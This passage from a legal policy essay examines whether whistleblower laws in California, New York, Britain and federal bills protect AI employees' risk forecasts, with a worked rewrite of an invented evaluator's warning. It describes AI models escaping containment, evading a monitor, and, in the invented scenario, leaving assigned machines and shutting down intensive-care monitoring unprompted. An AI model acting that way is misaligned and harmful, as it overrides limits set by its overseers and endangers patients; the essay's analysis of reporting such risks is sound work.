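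| The engineer is a covered employee | Probably, if the job includes testing containment |
| The recipient is on the list | Yes, a manager |
| The model could cause harm in one of the three ways | Yes, it evaded control in 4 of 50 runs |
| The risk is foreseeable and material | Some evidence, since the monitor missed three of the four escapes |
| More than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or damage could exceed $1 billion | Nothing |
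| The harm could come from a single incident | Nothing |

A British tribunal might ask the engineer how an escaped copy could hurt anyone. In California the engineer would also have to explain how it could hurt more than 50 people at once.

This requires several estimates. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of an escape within a year at 60%, the chance that an escaped copy then attacks a hospital network at 5%, and the chance that such an attack seriously injures more than 50 patients at 20%. The chance of the whole sequence is 60% × 5% × 20%, or 0.6%. The Act gives no figure for "material", so nobody can be sure whether 0.6% is enough. Under American securities law, courts weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude when deciding whether it is material. A court that did the same here would have good reason to treat a 0.6% chance of mass injury as material, provided the engineer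 had some basis for each estimate.

LawAI objects that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report. That is true when something limits the harm, such as when only 40 people work at the endangered site. But most harms from software have no such limit, and someone who expects about ten injuries may also see a material chance of more than 50. The Act's threshold depends on that chance, not on the most probable number. LawAI is still right that the threshold will probably discourage people from speaking, because AI risks are new and an employee can seldom say how many people a risk would affect.

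The requirement that harm occur in one of three ways excludes more warnings than the numerical threshold does. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by people falls outside the definition however large it is, so the evaluator who feared that criminals would use a model to shut down a hospital network could not rely on this part of the Act. The single-incident rule also excludes warnings about a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over several months.

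An employee could predict an event correctly and still be unprotected. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had predicted this would have described a model evading control, but to be protected would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape might injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

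The Act requires employees to have reasonable cause to believe in a risk, not proof of the damage it would cause. They can report a danger "before or after" it causes harm, as State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press. Some critics make the law sound stricter than it is. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the same newspaper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to be able to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The newspaper itself reported that in most cases someone must already have been hurt. It seems to have taken the Act's list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve actual harm, as the list of what employees may report. The Act instead uses that term to define which employees it covers and which incidents companies must disclose.

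### Who is left out

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could mean only a few members of a safety team, or it could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can count as a critical safety incident. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice in the logs that one has escaped might not be covered.

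The Act also doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to attack models in search of faults. Nor does it protect outside evaluators or board members. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but amendments in early September 2025 removed them. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting employees, contractors and third parties.

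The list of recipients also has gaps. The Act does not protect anyone for warning the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports and risk assessments, but it is not on the list for employees who warn of a catastrophic risk.

The rules on belief let an employee report an honest but weakly supported forecast without protecting them from retaliation. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. An employee can use this channel if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel exactly as intended and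 have no claim if managers worked out who had written the report. The difference between the two standards matters most for forecasts and technical opinions, because people can hold them sincerely on very little evidence.

### Reporting a broken promise instead

Many employees would be better protected if they reported a violation of the law. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects any employee who tells a government agency or a responsible manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation. SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of its own transparency rules, so employees without safety jobs are also protected when they report those.

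Those rules turn some company promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, or pay up to $1 million per violation. If the AI company promised in its framework not to release a model that escapes in more than 1% of tests, the engineer could compare that limit with the 8% measured in the sandbox. One company's published limit can be enough in California, whereas Mehlman needed a guideline that several oil companies shared.

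This protection depends on what the developer promises in its framework, though. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Like companies after *Mehlman*, it also has a reason to leave numbers out from the start.

The Act also forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". If the company had published a claim that its monitor reliably contained the model, the engineer's opinion that the monitor was inadequate could help show that the claim was false. The company would have a defense if it had made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable in the circumstances, and it could point to experts on its staff who trusted the monitor. But the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and evidence that managers had seen the test results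 before making the claim would support that belief better than another opinion about the monitor.

### New York's general law

New York's Labor Law section 740 is shorter and broader. The text published by the New York State Senate bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing, or threatening to disclose, a practice that the employee "reasonably believes" violates the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Employees may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body. The law also protects employees who object to such a practice or refuse to take part in it, and it applies whether or not these actions are part of their job duties. According to LawAI, it covers contractors, and serious harm to even one person can be enough.

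Before 2022, New York's law would have protected almost no forecasts. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, a law firm's copy of the earlier text, shows that the employer had to be breaking the law and that the violation itself had to create the danger. A reasonable belief was not enough. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), New York's Appellate Division required "proof of an actual violation" and upheld the dismissal of a claim without a trial, citing a 1996 decision of the state's highest court. That rule would not have protected an engineer who predicted that a lawful product would hurt people.

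The danger requirement could defeat a claim even when the employer had allegedly broken the law. According to FindLaw's *Katz v. Quality Building Services*, Jeffrey Katz alleged that a building services company had continually failed to check whether job applicants could legally work in the United States. The appeal judges held that this did not create a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They did not call the danger speculative or discuss how probable any harm was. Like Capeling's claim about missing contracts, Katz's claim rested on a fact with no evident connection to danger. Today Katz could rely on a reasonable belief that the company was violating immigration law, without showing any danger.

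No New York court seems to have ruled, under the wording in force since 2022, on whether a predicted danger was too speculative. In New York Courts' *Cueto v. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), the employer argued that Nicole Cueto could not show that she reasonably believed there was a violation. Under the old law, an employer could have demanded proof of an actual violation. When a case about a forecast arises, judges may look to *Chambers*, the federal case about the police chief, because both laws use the phrase "substantial and specific danger". If they do, an employee who can explain how the harm would happen will be much better protected than one who only predicts it.

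The AI engineer would have a better claim in a New York office than in a San Francisco one, because New York law would not require a catastrophe, a particular job title or a minimum number of casualties. The company could still object that a model it has not yet released does not "pose" a danger. The engineer could best respond that the law covers an employer's "policy" as well as its activities, and that a decision to release the model in March is already a policy.

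New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, but it leaves whistleblower protection to section 740, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

### The federal bill and the failure to respond

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors at almost any business, whatever the size of its models. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a responsible person inside the company. Someone who won a case could get their job back with double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract to force the dispute into arbitration.

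The bill would protect reports of an "AI violation", which can be either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security. In the second case, the violation is the failure to respond, so a danger alone does not qualify.

Sayidali and her co-authors describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a critique by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the words about an appropriate response limit this protection. The limit would matter most for the first person to notice a problem. If the AI engineer reported the escapes on the morning after the test, the company would not yet have had time to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect that report, although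 it would protect a complaint a month later that nobody had fixed the monitor. The engineer could answer that the company already had the logs and still planned to release the model in March. An engineer who found the problem before anyone had made such a plan would have a weaker case.

On the other hand, the word "appropriately" leaves room for value judgments, which most whistleblower laws do not. An employee who says a company responded inappropriately to a danger is judging how much risk is acceptable, which is close to calling the company's conduct reckless. The employee would not have to prove that judgment correct, because the bill protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation. A court would still want to know what the danger was and what the company had done about it.

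The bill's other category, an "AI security vulnerability", requires much less prediction. It is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". No one has to be in danger, and a possibility is enough. A model that copies its weights to an outside computer may leave them where a stranger can take them, so the engineer could report the four escapes as a vulnerability without predicting any injury. The definition seems to have been written with spies and thieves in mind, but nothing in it excludes cases where a model's escape gives them access to the weights.

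The bill was still with a Senate committee in June 2026, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on the bill tracker PolicySoup. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. A proposed amendment does not automatically get a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 23 lists many amendments to the defense bill that were "ordered to lie on the table", where they stay unless a senator calls them up.

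### The frontier AI bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broader law, the Great American AI Act. The draft included whistleblower protections for employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would turn leading state rules against retaliation into national standards. If California's rule became the national one, its threshold of more than 50 casualties would apply nationwide.

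The two representatives developed part of that draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as California's, but it also includes help with a "cyber weapon", so the evaluator who feared that criminals would attack a hospital network could be describing a catastrophic risk.

The July bill also defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. An engineer who calls a release reckless is making much the same comparison and concluding that the benefits are not worth the danger. If Congress made it unlawful to release a model that failed this test, the engineer's value judgment would become an opinion about whether the company was breaking the law.

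Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which is now one of three major bills on frontier AI. The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three on testing, licensing, liability and the power to block dangerous models, but does not mention protection for employees. This is weak evidence that the bills contain none, since a short news analysis could easily leave it out.

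The three bills could help employees even without a whistleblower provision. LawAI explains that Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers violations of federal as well as state law. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, so a California employee could report violations of those standards and rely on the existing state law. Hashim and colleagues write that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would help less because it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would help contractors in California unless Congress also passed something like Grassley's bill.

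### How broad the wording should be

Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees should not have to find a violation before warning the government, because many of the most serious risks from AI are not yet illegal. They cite a June 2024 open letter in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn about such risks. Their argument is strong where legislators have not yet written safety rules, and somewhat weaker where companies already have to follow their own published frameworks.

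The main argument for narrower wording is that it limits misuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify for the protections, more of them will use them unfairly. AI companies had also warned that insiders might reveal proprietary information. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

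Concern about trade secrets justifies little of the narrowing of protection. California protects reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers, and exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report to another agency. Misuse is a more serious concern, because an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a warning first. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Extending protection to more people would expose companies to more such disputes.

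Requiring reasonable grounds is a better way to limit misuse than excluding people by job title. LawAI sees one advantage in defining covered employees narrowly, because safety staff are well placed to assess risks and will send better-informed reports. But a court can consider expertise when deciding whether a belief was reasonable, as the British appeal judges did in *Capeling*. An outsider with a poor reason for a forecast would still lose, while a contractor who had run the tests could win. It is hard to see why that contractor should have less protection than an employee who only read the results.

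The threshold of more than 50 casualties is also hard to defend as a condition for protecting whistleblowers. It makes some sense in the rules on what companies must plan for, since regulators cannot supervise every small risk. But the Attorney General can easily set aside a report about a smaller danger, while an employee who misjudges the size of a danger may lose their job. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators have to weigh disclosures against trade secrets, but still prefers the federal bill because it covers more people and more kinds of report.

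Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about a safety practice that might be legal. New York law had already protected such reports for nearly four years, and the newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads also protected them. Those precedents make the broader wording look less risky than its opponents suggest, although employees in those industries don't have to forecast what a new kind of software will do.

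### Use so far

Starting January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized information about the warnings that covered employees have sent. There will be no official figures before then. The warnings themselves are confidential, so the public may learn how many were sent but not whether they contained test results, opinions or forecasts.

The new rules can leave out concerns about child safety. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising such concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, harm to children who use a product would not normally be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it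 would not happen in a single incident or in one of the three listed ways. She would probably have to show instead that she reasonably believed the launch would break a law. In New York she could argue that the product was a substantial and specific danger.

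## Rewriting an AI risk forecast as protected information

In September 2026 two researchers at Anthropic warned on X that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Neither case involves known retaliation, since Coxon resigned and nobody has reported that Anthropic punished Hubinger. But their posts are good examples of what frightened AI employees write, and most of the sentences would be unlikely to qualify for protection under whistleblower law.

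### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* gives the fullest account of Coxon's post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger, as well as Coxon's remark about private fears.

| Statement | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| Coxon: "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Value judgment |
| Coxon: AI models will soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything" | Forecast |
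| Coxon: the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Fact about what other people believe |
| Coxon: senior people sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately" | Observed fact, without names or dates |
| Hubinger: the chance that AI kills everyone is ">10% within the next decade" | Forecast |
| Hubinger: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" | Fact about the company |
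| Hubinger: Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve it | Technical opinion |

Hubinger's number got most of the attention. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that it was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that such probabilities are not measurements. According to GDN Online, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how later ones could wipe people out. A judge could learn from the post how worried he was, but not why. Capeling's claim about missing contracts failed for a similar reason.

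Hubinger's sentence about the missing plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would be more useful in court, because he runs the research that would have to produce the plan. He was describing work he knows, as Weyers was when he said that the applicants could not safely operate Tshwane's network. The sentence would matter even more if Anthropic had told a regulator or investors that it had a plan.

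Coxon's remark about private fears could also interest a lawyer, because California forbids frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But Coxon did not identify an executive, a public statement or a private conversation, so an investigator would have nothing specific to investigate.

Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but also thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. Both views can be right. An expert's alarm is a good reason for an official to investigate, but most whistleblower laws require more than alarm before they protect the expert. Coxon and Hubinger also addressed the public, which makes protection harder to get in Britain and the EU and impossible under California's AI law.

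### Rewriting an invented warning

The following example is invented. An evaluator, someone who tests models at an AI company, sends this warning to a manager.

> There is a 15% chance that our next model causes a mass-casualty incident within a year, and releasing it is reckless.

This is a forecast followed by a value judgment, with no facts about the model. If the evaluator has evidence, they can first improve the statement by including the test results and explaining how the team got them.

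> From November 2 to 13 we gave the model 200 maintenance jobs on a copy of a hospital group's computer network, with the tools customers will get. In 12 runs it left the machines we had assigned to it. In 5 of those it shut down the system that monitors intensive-care patients. Nobody had told it to do either. The logs are in the evaluation team's November folder.

The manager can now check the claim. The evaluator mentions the tools because the company could otherwise object that the test was unrealistic. Five runs out of 200 is 2.5%, but the evaluator gives the counts because, with so few events, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The behavior is plausible, since in July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies.

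The evaluator should then report what the company's own experts concluded.

> Our five risk assessors reviewed the runs on November 20. Four concluded that our safeguards would not reliably prevent this on a real network. The fifth thought the copy was easier to attack than a real hospital.

The four assessors gave an opinion, but it is a fact that they gave it, and anyone can read their review. Watkinson's disclosure of a barrister's advice had the same advantage. Leaving out the fifth assessor would be a mistake, because the evaluator knows about the disagreement, and a court would take it into account when judging whether the evaluator's belief was reasonable.

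A comparison with what the company has told other people comes next.

> On December 1 our website said that the model "stays within the systems it is given". The risk assessment we sent to the EU's AI Office does not mention the hospital tests.

These two sentences let the evaluator report a suspected wrong that has already happened, just as Anastasiou's estimate became evidence that executives had misled investors. The evaluator does not say anyone lied, because whoever wrote the website may never have seen the tests.

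So far the warning has not explained how anyone would get hurt. It needs a cause, a trigger and a time.

> The model shuts down other systems when they get in the way of its job. Patients will be at risk once we give hospitals the version with administrator rights, which we plan to do on March 1. One customer monitors 140 intensive-care beds from a single system, so one shutdown could injure more than 50 people. I think there is a 50% chance of a dangerous shutdown at a hospital within a year. If one happens, I think there is a 30% chance that staff cannot restore monitoring in time. If they can't, I think there is a 20% chance that more than 50 patients die or suffer serious injury. Together, these give about a 3% chance overall.

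The original figure was 15%, but when the evaluator wrote down the steps, their probabilities multiplied to 3% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2). An honest employee would then report the lower figure. This makes very little legal difference, because neither figure is "likely" under *Kraus*, and no court has drawn a line between 3% and 15% for any of the other tests. The lower figure is also easier to defend, because readers can dispute each step. A hospital engineer, for instance, might dispute one because they know that staff can nearly always restore monitoring within minutes.

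If anyone is already exposed to the danger, the evaluator should say so.

> Two hospitals have been trying out this version since December 7, with administrator rights.

This may be the most valuable sentence in the warning, because it means patients may be in danger now. An evaluator who knows of no such trial can't add it. But a model can put outsiders at risk without being on sale, as the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests showed.

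The value judgment can stay, at the end.

> I think it would be reckless to release this version in March. Nothing above depends on that opinion.

The word "reckless" shows the manager how seriously the evaluator takes the results. If a judge deleted it, as Mr Justice Langstaff deleted "inappropriate" in *Kilraine*, the rest of the warning would be unaffected.

### Both versions under five laws

No court has applied any of these laws to a warning about an AI model, so every result below is a prediction, though in some places a court has ruled on a similar statement. The last column lists the points that rest only on inference.

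In every row of the table, the evaluator is assumed to be sincere and to tell a manager. The South African row is for an employer in that country. The federal row is for an evaluator who works for a US government agency that plans to install the model in its own hospitals.

| Law | Original warning | Rewritten warning | Inference, because no court has ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probably not protected, because it lacks the factual content that *Kilraine* requires | Probably protected | That a 3% chance of mass injury means patients are "endangered" |
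| South Africa | Doubtful. *Tshwane* accepts an expert's opinion as information, but *Radebe* suggests that it needs some facts | Probably protected | That a risk with a low stated probability is enough |
| US federal employees | Probably not protected. The Board rejected Chambers's unsupported prediction of deaths | Probably protected, like Braga's warning about body armor | That very grave harm can make up for a low probability |
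| California, SB 53 | Probably not protected, because it does not say how the model would cause a disaster | Probably protected, if the evaluator is a covered employee of a frontier developer | Everything, including whether 3% is "material" |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Not protected, because it identifies no breach | Probably protected as a report about the missing tests | That leaving out the tests breaches the AI Act |

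The rewritten warning has a stronger claim to protection under all five laws, but for different reasons. In Britain the hospital trial matters most. In California the evaluator needs the 140 beds and the fact that the model acted without instructions. Under EU law the most important fact is the omission from the company's risk assessment, which a reader worried about patients might dismiss as paperwork. An employee who shortens a warning like this should be careful about which facts to cut.

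Small changes in the facts could also change the results. If no customer monitored more than 40 beds from one system, the evaluator would have trouble showing a catastrophic risk under California law, but the British claim would not change. Without the trial at two hospitals, the British claim would depend on the March release, which the company has at least scheduled.

Even the original warning might qualify in Britain if the evaluator had sent it just after watching the test runs with the manager, because under *Kilraine* a tribunal can consider the context of a disclosure.

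### A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths

Many AI forecasts involve a small chance of a very large disaster. The expected number of deaths is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths gives 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths.

The last two rows of the table below use estimates from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The survey gives the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, first as a baseline and then assuming that AI models gain several hypothetical abilities.

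| Forecast | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | More probable than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain loss | 100% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| A rare disaster | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | No |
| Epidemic, baseline | 0.3% a year | 100,000 | 300 a year | No |
| Epidemic, with more capable AI | 1.5% a year | 100,000 | 1,500 a year | No |

A company deciding how much to spend on safety should take the first two rows about equally seriously. Yet under *Kraus*, only the certain loss counts as "likely". A company would have to take 69 separate 1% risks before a disaster became more probable than not. The British employee's best argument is again that the risk itself endangers people. In the United States, the argument is that courts should consider the severity of the harm as well as its probability.

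An employee should state the probability and the size of the disaster separately, as a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, and then, if it helps, give the expected number of 100 deaths as an average. The employee should not write that the release "will kill 100 people", because the forecast is that either nobody dies or 10,000 people do. A tribunal could fairly say that no reasonable person would predict 100 deaths.

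In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) assumed that AI would enable another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help attackers plan. He estimated that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed his work. Their median estimates were lower, at 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year.

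Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the annual probability and 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths a year. But even the low end is more than a thousand expected deaths a year, so a court could find that an employee who relied on such an estimate reasonably believed there was a serious danger, without deciding which number was right. If courts protected only forecasts with a precise and reliable number, no honest estimate of this kind could qualify.

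### What makes such a forecast reasonable

One way to judge the evaluator's 15% is to compare it with other experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031.

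Multiplying the two figures (62% × 25%) gives about 15%. This is only a rough guide, because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. But the evaluator's first forecast gave one model, in one year, roughly the same probability that the experts gave every AI system in the world over about five years. Without inside evidence, a court could easily find that forecast unreasonable. Even 3% in a year is about as high as the experts' yearly rate for all AI systems together. The evaluator can point to the hospital tests to explain why this model is unusually dangerous, but someone relying on general knowledge about AI could not.

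An expert survey can help an employee show that other informed people share a fear, but it is weak evidence for a particular number. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That is higher than 15%, even though the event is mostly much worse. The two surveys are hard to compare because this one reports means and also counts harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the choice of experts and the wording of questions can change survey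 answers substantially.

Hubinger's estimate is well above the median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Even assuming rapid progress in AI by 2030, the median expert gave a 5% chance that by 2050 an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10% that one would kill everyone within a decade. Some insiders are more pessimistic. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. The law allows for more than one reasonable view, so being in a minority would not defeat Hubinger's claim. But he would have to explain what he knows or how he reasons, because the number alone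 doesn't show either.

A court can't simply trust the people with the best forecasting record, because both superforecasters and experts have underestimated AI progress. In 2022, 169 of them took part in a large forecasting tournament, and the answers to 38 of its questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. An employer therefore can't dismiss a forecast as unreasonable just because it assumes fast progress.

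More recent forecasts of progress have been better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on danger. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it.

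But accuracy about the near future does not settle arguments about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly. A tribunal therefore could not use Hubinger's past predictions about test scores to decide whether his fear was reasonable.

Other evidence suggests that some fears have been exaggerated. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to learn skills used in building a virus from its genetic code. Everyone could search the internet, and 77 of them could also use the best AI models of mid-2025. Four of those 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

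The result surprised the experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed. The virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, judges should be careful about giving weight to a speaker's expertise, as the courts did in *Tshwane* and *Chambers*. The virologists knew laboratories well but misjudged what beginners could do there with AI's help. Similarly, the evaluator knows how the model behaves but may know little about how a hospital copes with a computer failure, and should ask someone who does.

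An employee who now predicted that a model would help amateurs make a biological weapon, relying only on its scores in written biology tests, would have to address this trial. Ignoring it would be a little like Gawlik's failure to open the patients' paper files.

The trial does not rule out such a forecast, though. It used models that are now more than a year old. People with AI got further through the tasks' steps, and after pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues, who include Righetti, warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case for frontier models. An employee with good results from a newer model could reasonably reach a different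 conclusion.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An employee who likewise revises a forecast when new evidence arrives, and records the change, will look more reasonable than one who, like Argence-Lafon, repeats it with more confidence.

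### Is this just an opinion in better clothes?

Someone could object that the rewritten warning contains the same opinion as the original, and that the evaluator has only learned to phrase it as a lawyer would. If so, protection would depend on style, and employees with good advice would get it while equally worried colleagues would not.

But the rewriting changed what the evaluator claimed. The probability fell from 15% to 3%, the evaluator disclosed that an assessor disagreed, and the manager can now check nearly every claim. An employee who has only a bad feeling about a model cannot follow the same steps, because they have no test results or review to report.

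The objection is partly right, because a clever employee can surround a weak forecast with accurate but irrelevant facts, and precise figures may impress people. Courts have a reasonable answer in *Chambers*, where the Board let facts support a general warning only if both concerned the same danger. Under that rule, counts of the model's spelling mistakes would not help the evaluator, however accurate they were.

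Someone who has just discovered an emergency can send a short warning first and the details later, because a British tribunal may read several messages together, as in *Norbrook*.

### Confidential facts

A more practical worry is that any fact the evaluator adds may be confidential. Coxon's post revealed very little about Anthropic's models, which made it hard for the company to accuse him of leaking secrets but also hard for anyone to check what he wrote.

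A report to a manager who is allowed to see the test results raises few secrecy problems, because the information stays inside the company. For reports to outsiders, the law often overrides the contract. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act voids any part of an agreement that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. California forbids frontier developers to enforce contracts that stop covered employees from making reports SB 53 protects. Article 21 of the EU Directive shields people from liability for breaking confidentiality if they reasonably believed they had to disclose the information to reveal a breach.

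These rules override the contract only if the disclosure meets the law's other conditions for protection, and a detailed report is more likely to meet them. A vague report to a regulator may reveal no secrets, but it may also leave the employer free to punish the person who sent it.

An employee takes a much greater risk by going to a journalist. SB 53 would not protect the rewritten warning if the evaluator sent it to a newspaper, and the company could then treat every test result in it as a leak. The warning may therefore be one of the most dangerous things to publish, even though it may also be the safest thing to send to a manager.

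The evaluator should also leave out confidential facts that do not help show the danger, such as the budget figure that Chambers gave a reporter. The warning should include the number of runs, but not the code that let the model leave its assigned machines, the price the hospitals paid or the names of patients. The evaluator can say where the logs are without attaching them, and an investigator can ask for them if necessary.

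Some employees will be unable to share enough information to make their warning convincing. Others will find that everyone accepts the facts and disagrees only about the release. Either group may be better off with a procedure that protects the dissenting opinion itself.

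## Procedures that protect a dissenting opinion itself

Whistleblower laws protect an opinion, if at all, because of what it shows about a wrong or a danger, but a few institutions protect professional disagreement for its own sake. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has a detailed procedure for this. Its staff can file a *differing professional opinion*, a formal objection that managers must answer, without alleging wrongdoing.

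### How the NRC reviews a disagreement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), an internal directive, sets out the full procedure as it stood before the agency shortened it in 2025 and 2026. Employees and contractors could object to any established technical, legal or policy position related to the agency's mission, not only those about reactors. The agency's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005*, for example, concerns recordkeeping in a regional office.

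Objections to a draft went through a separate *non-concurrence process*, and allegations of fraud, misconduct or mismanagement went to the inspector general. The procedure therefore covered the policy disagreements that the federal whistleblower statute mostly excludes, and left out much of what the statute protects.

Filers had to explain what would happen if the agency did not adopt their view, so every filing had to contain a forecast. They also rated the issue's safety significance as high, medium or low, and could suggest experts to review it.

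| Step | Who was responsible | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
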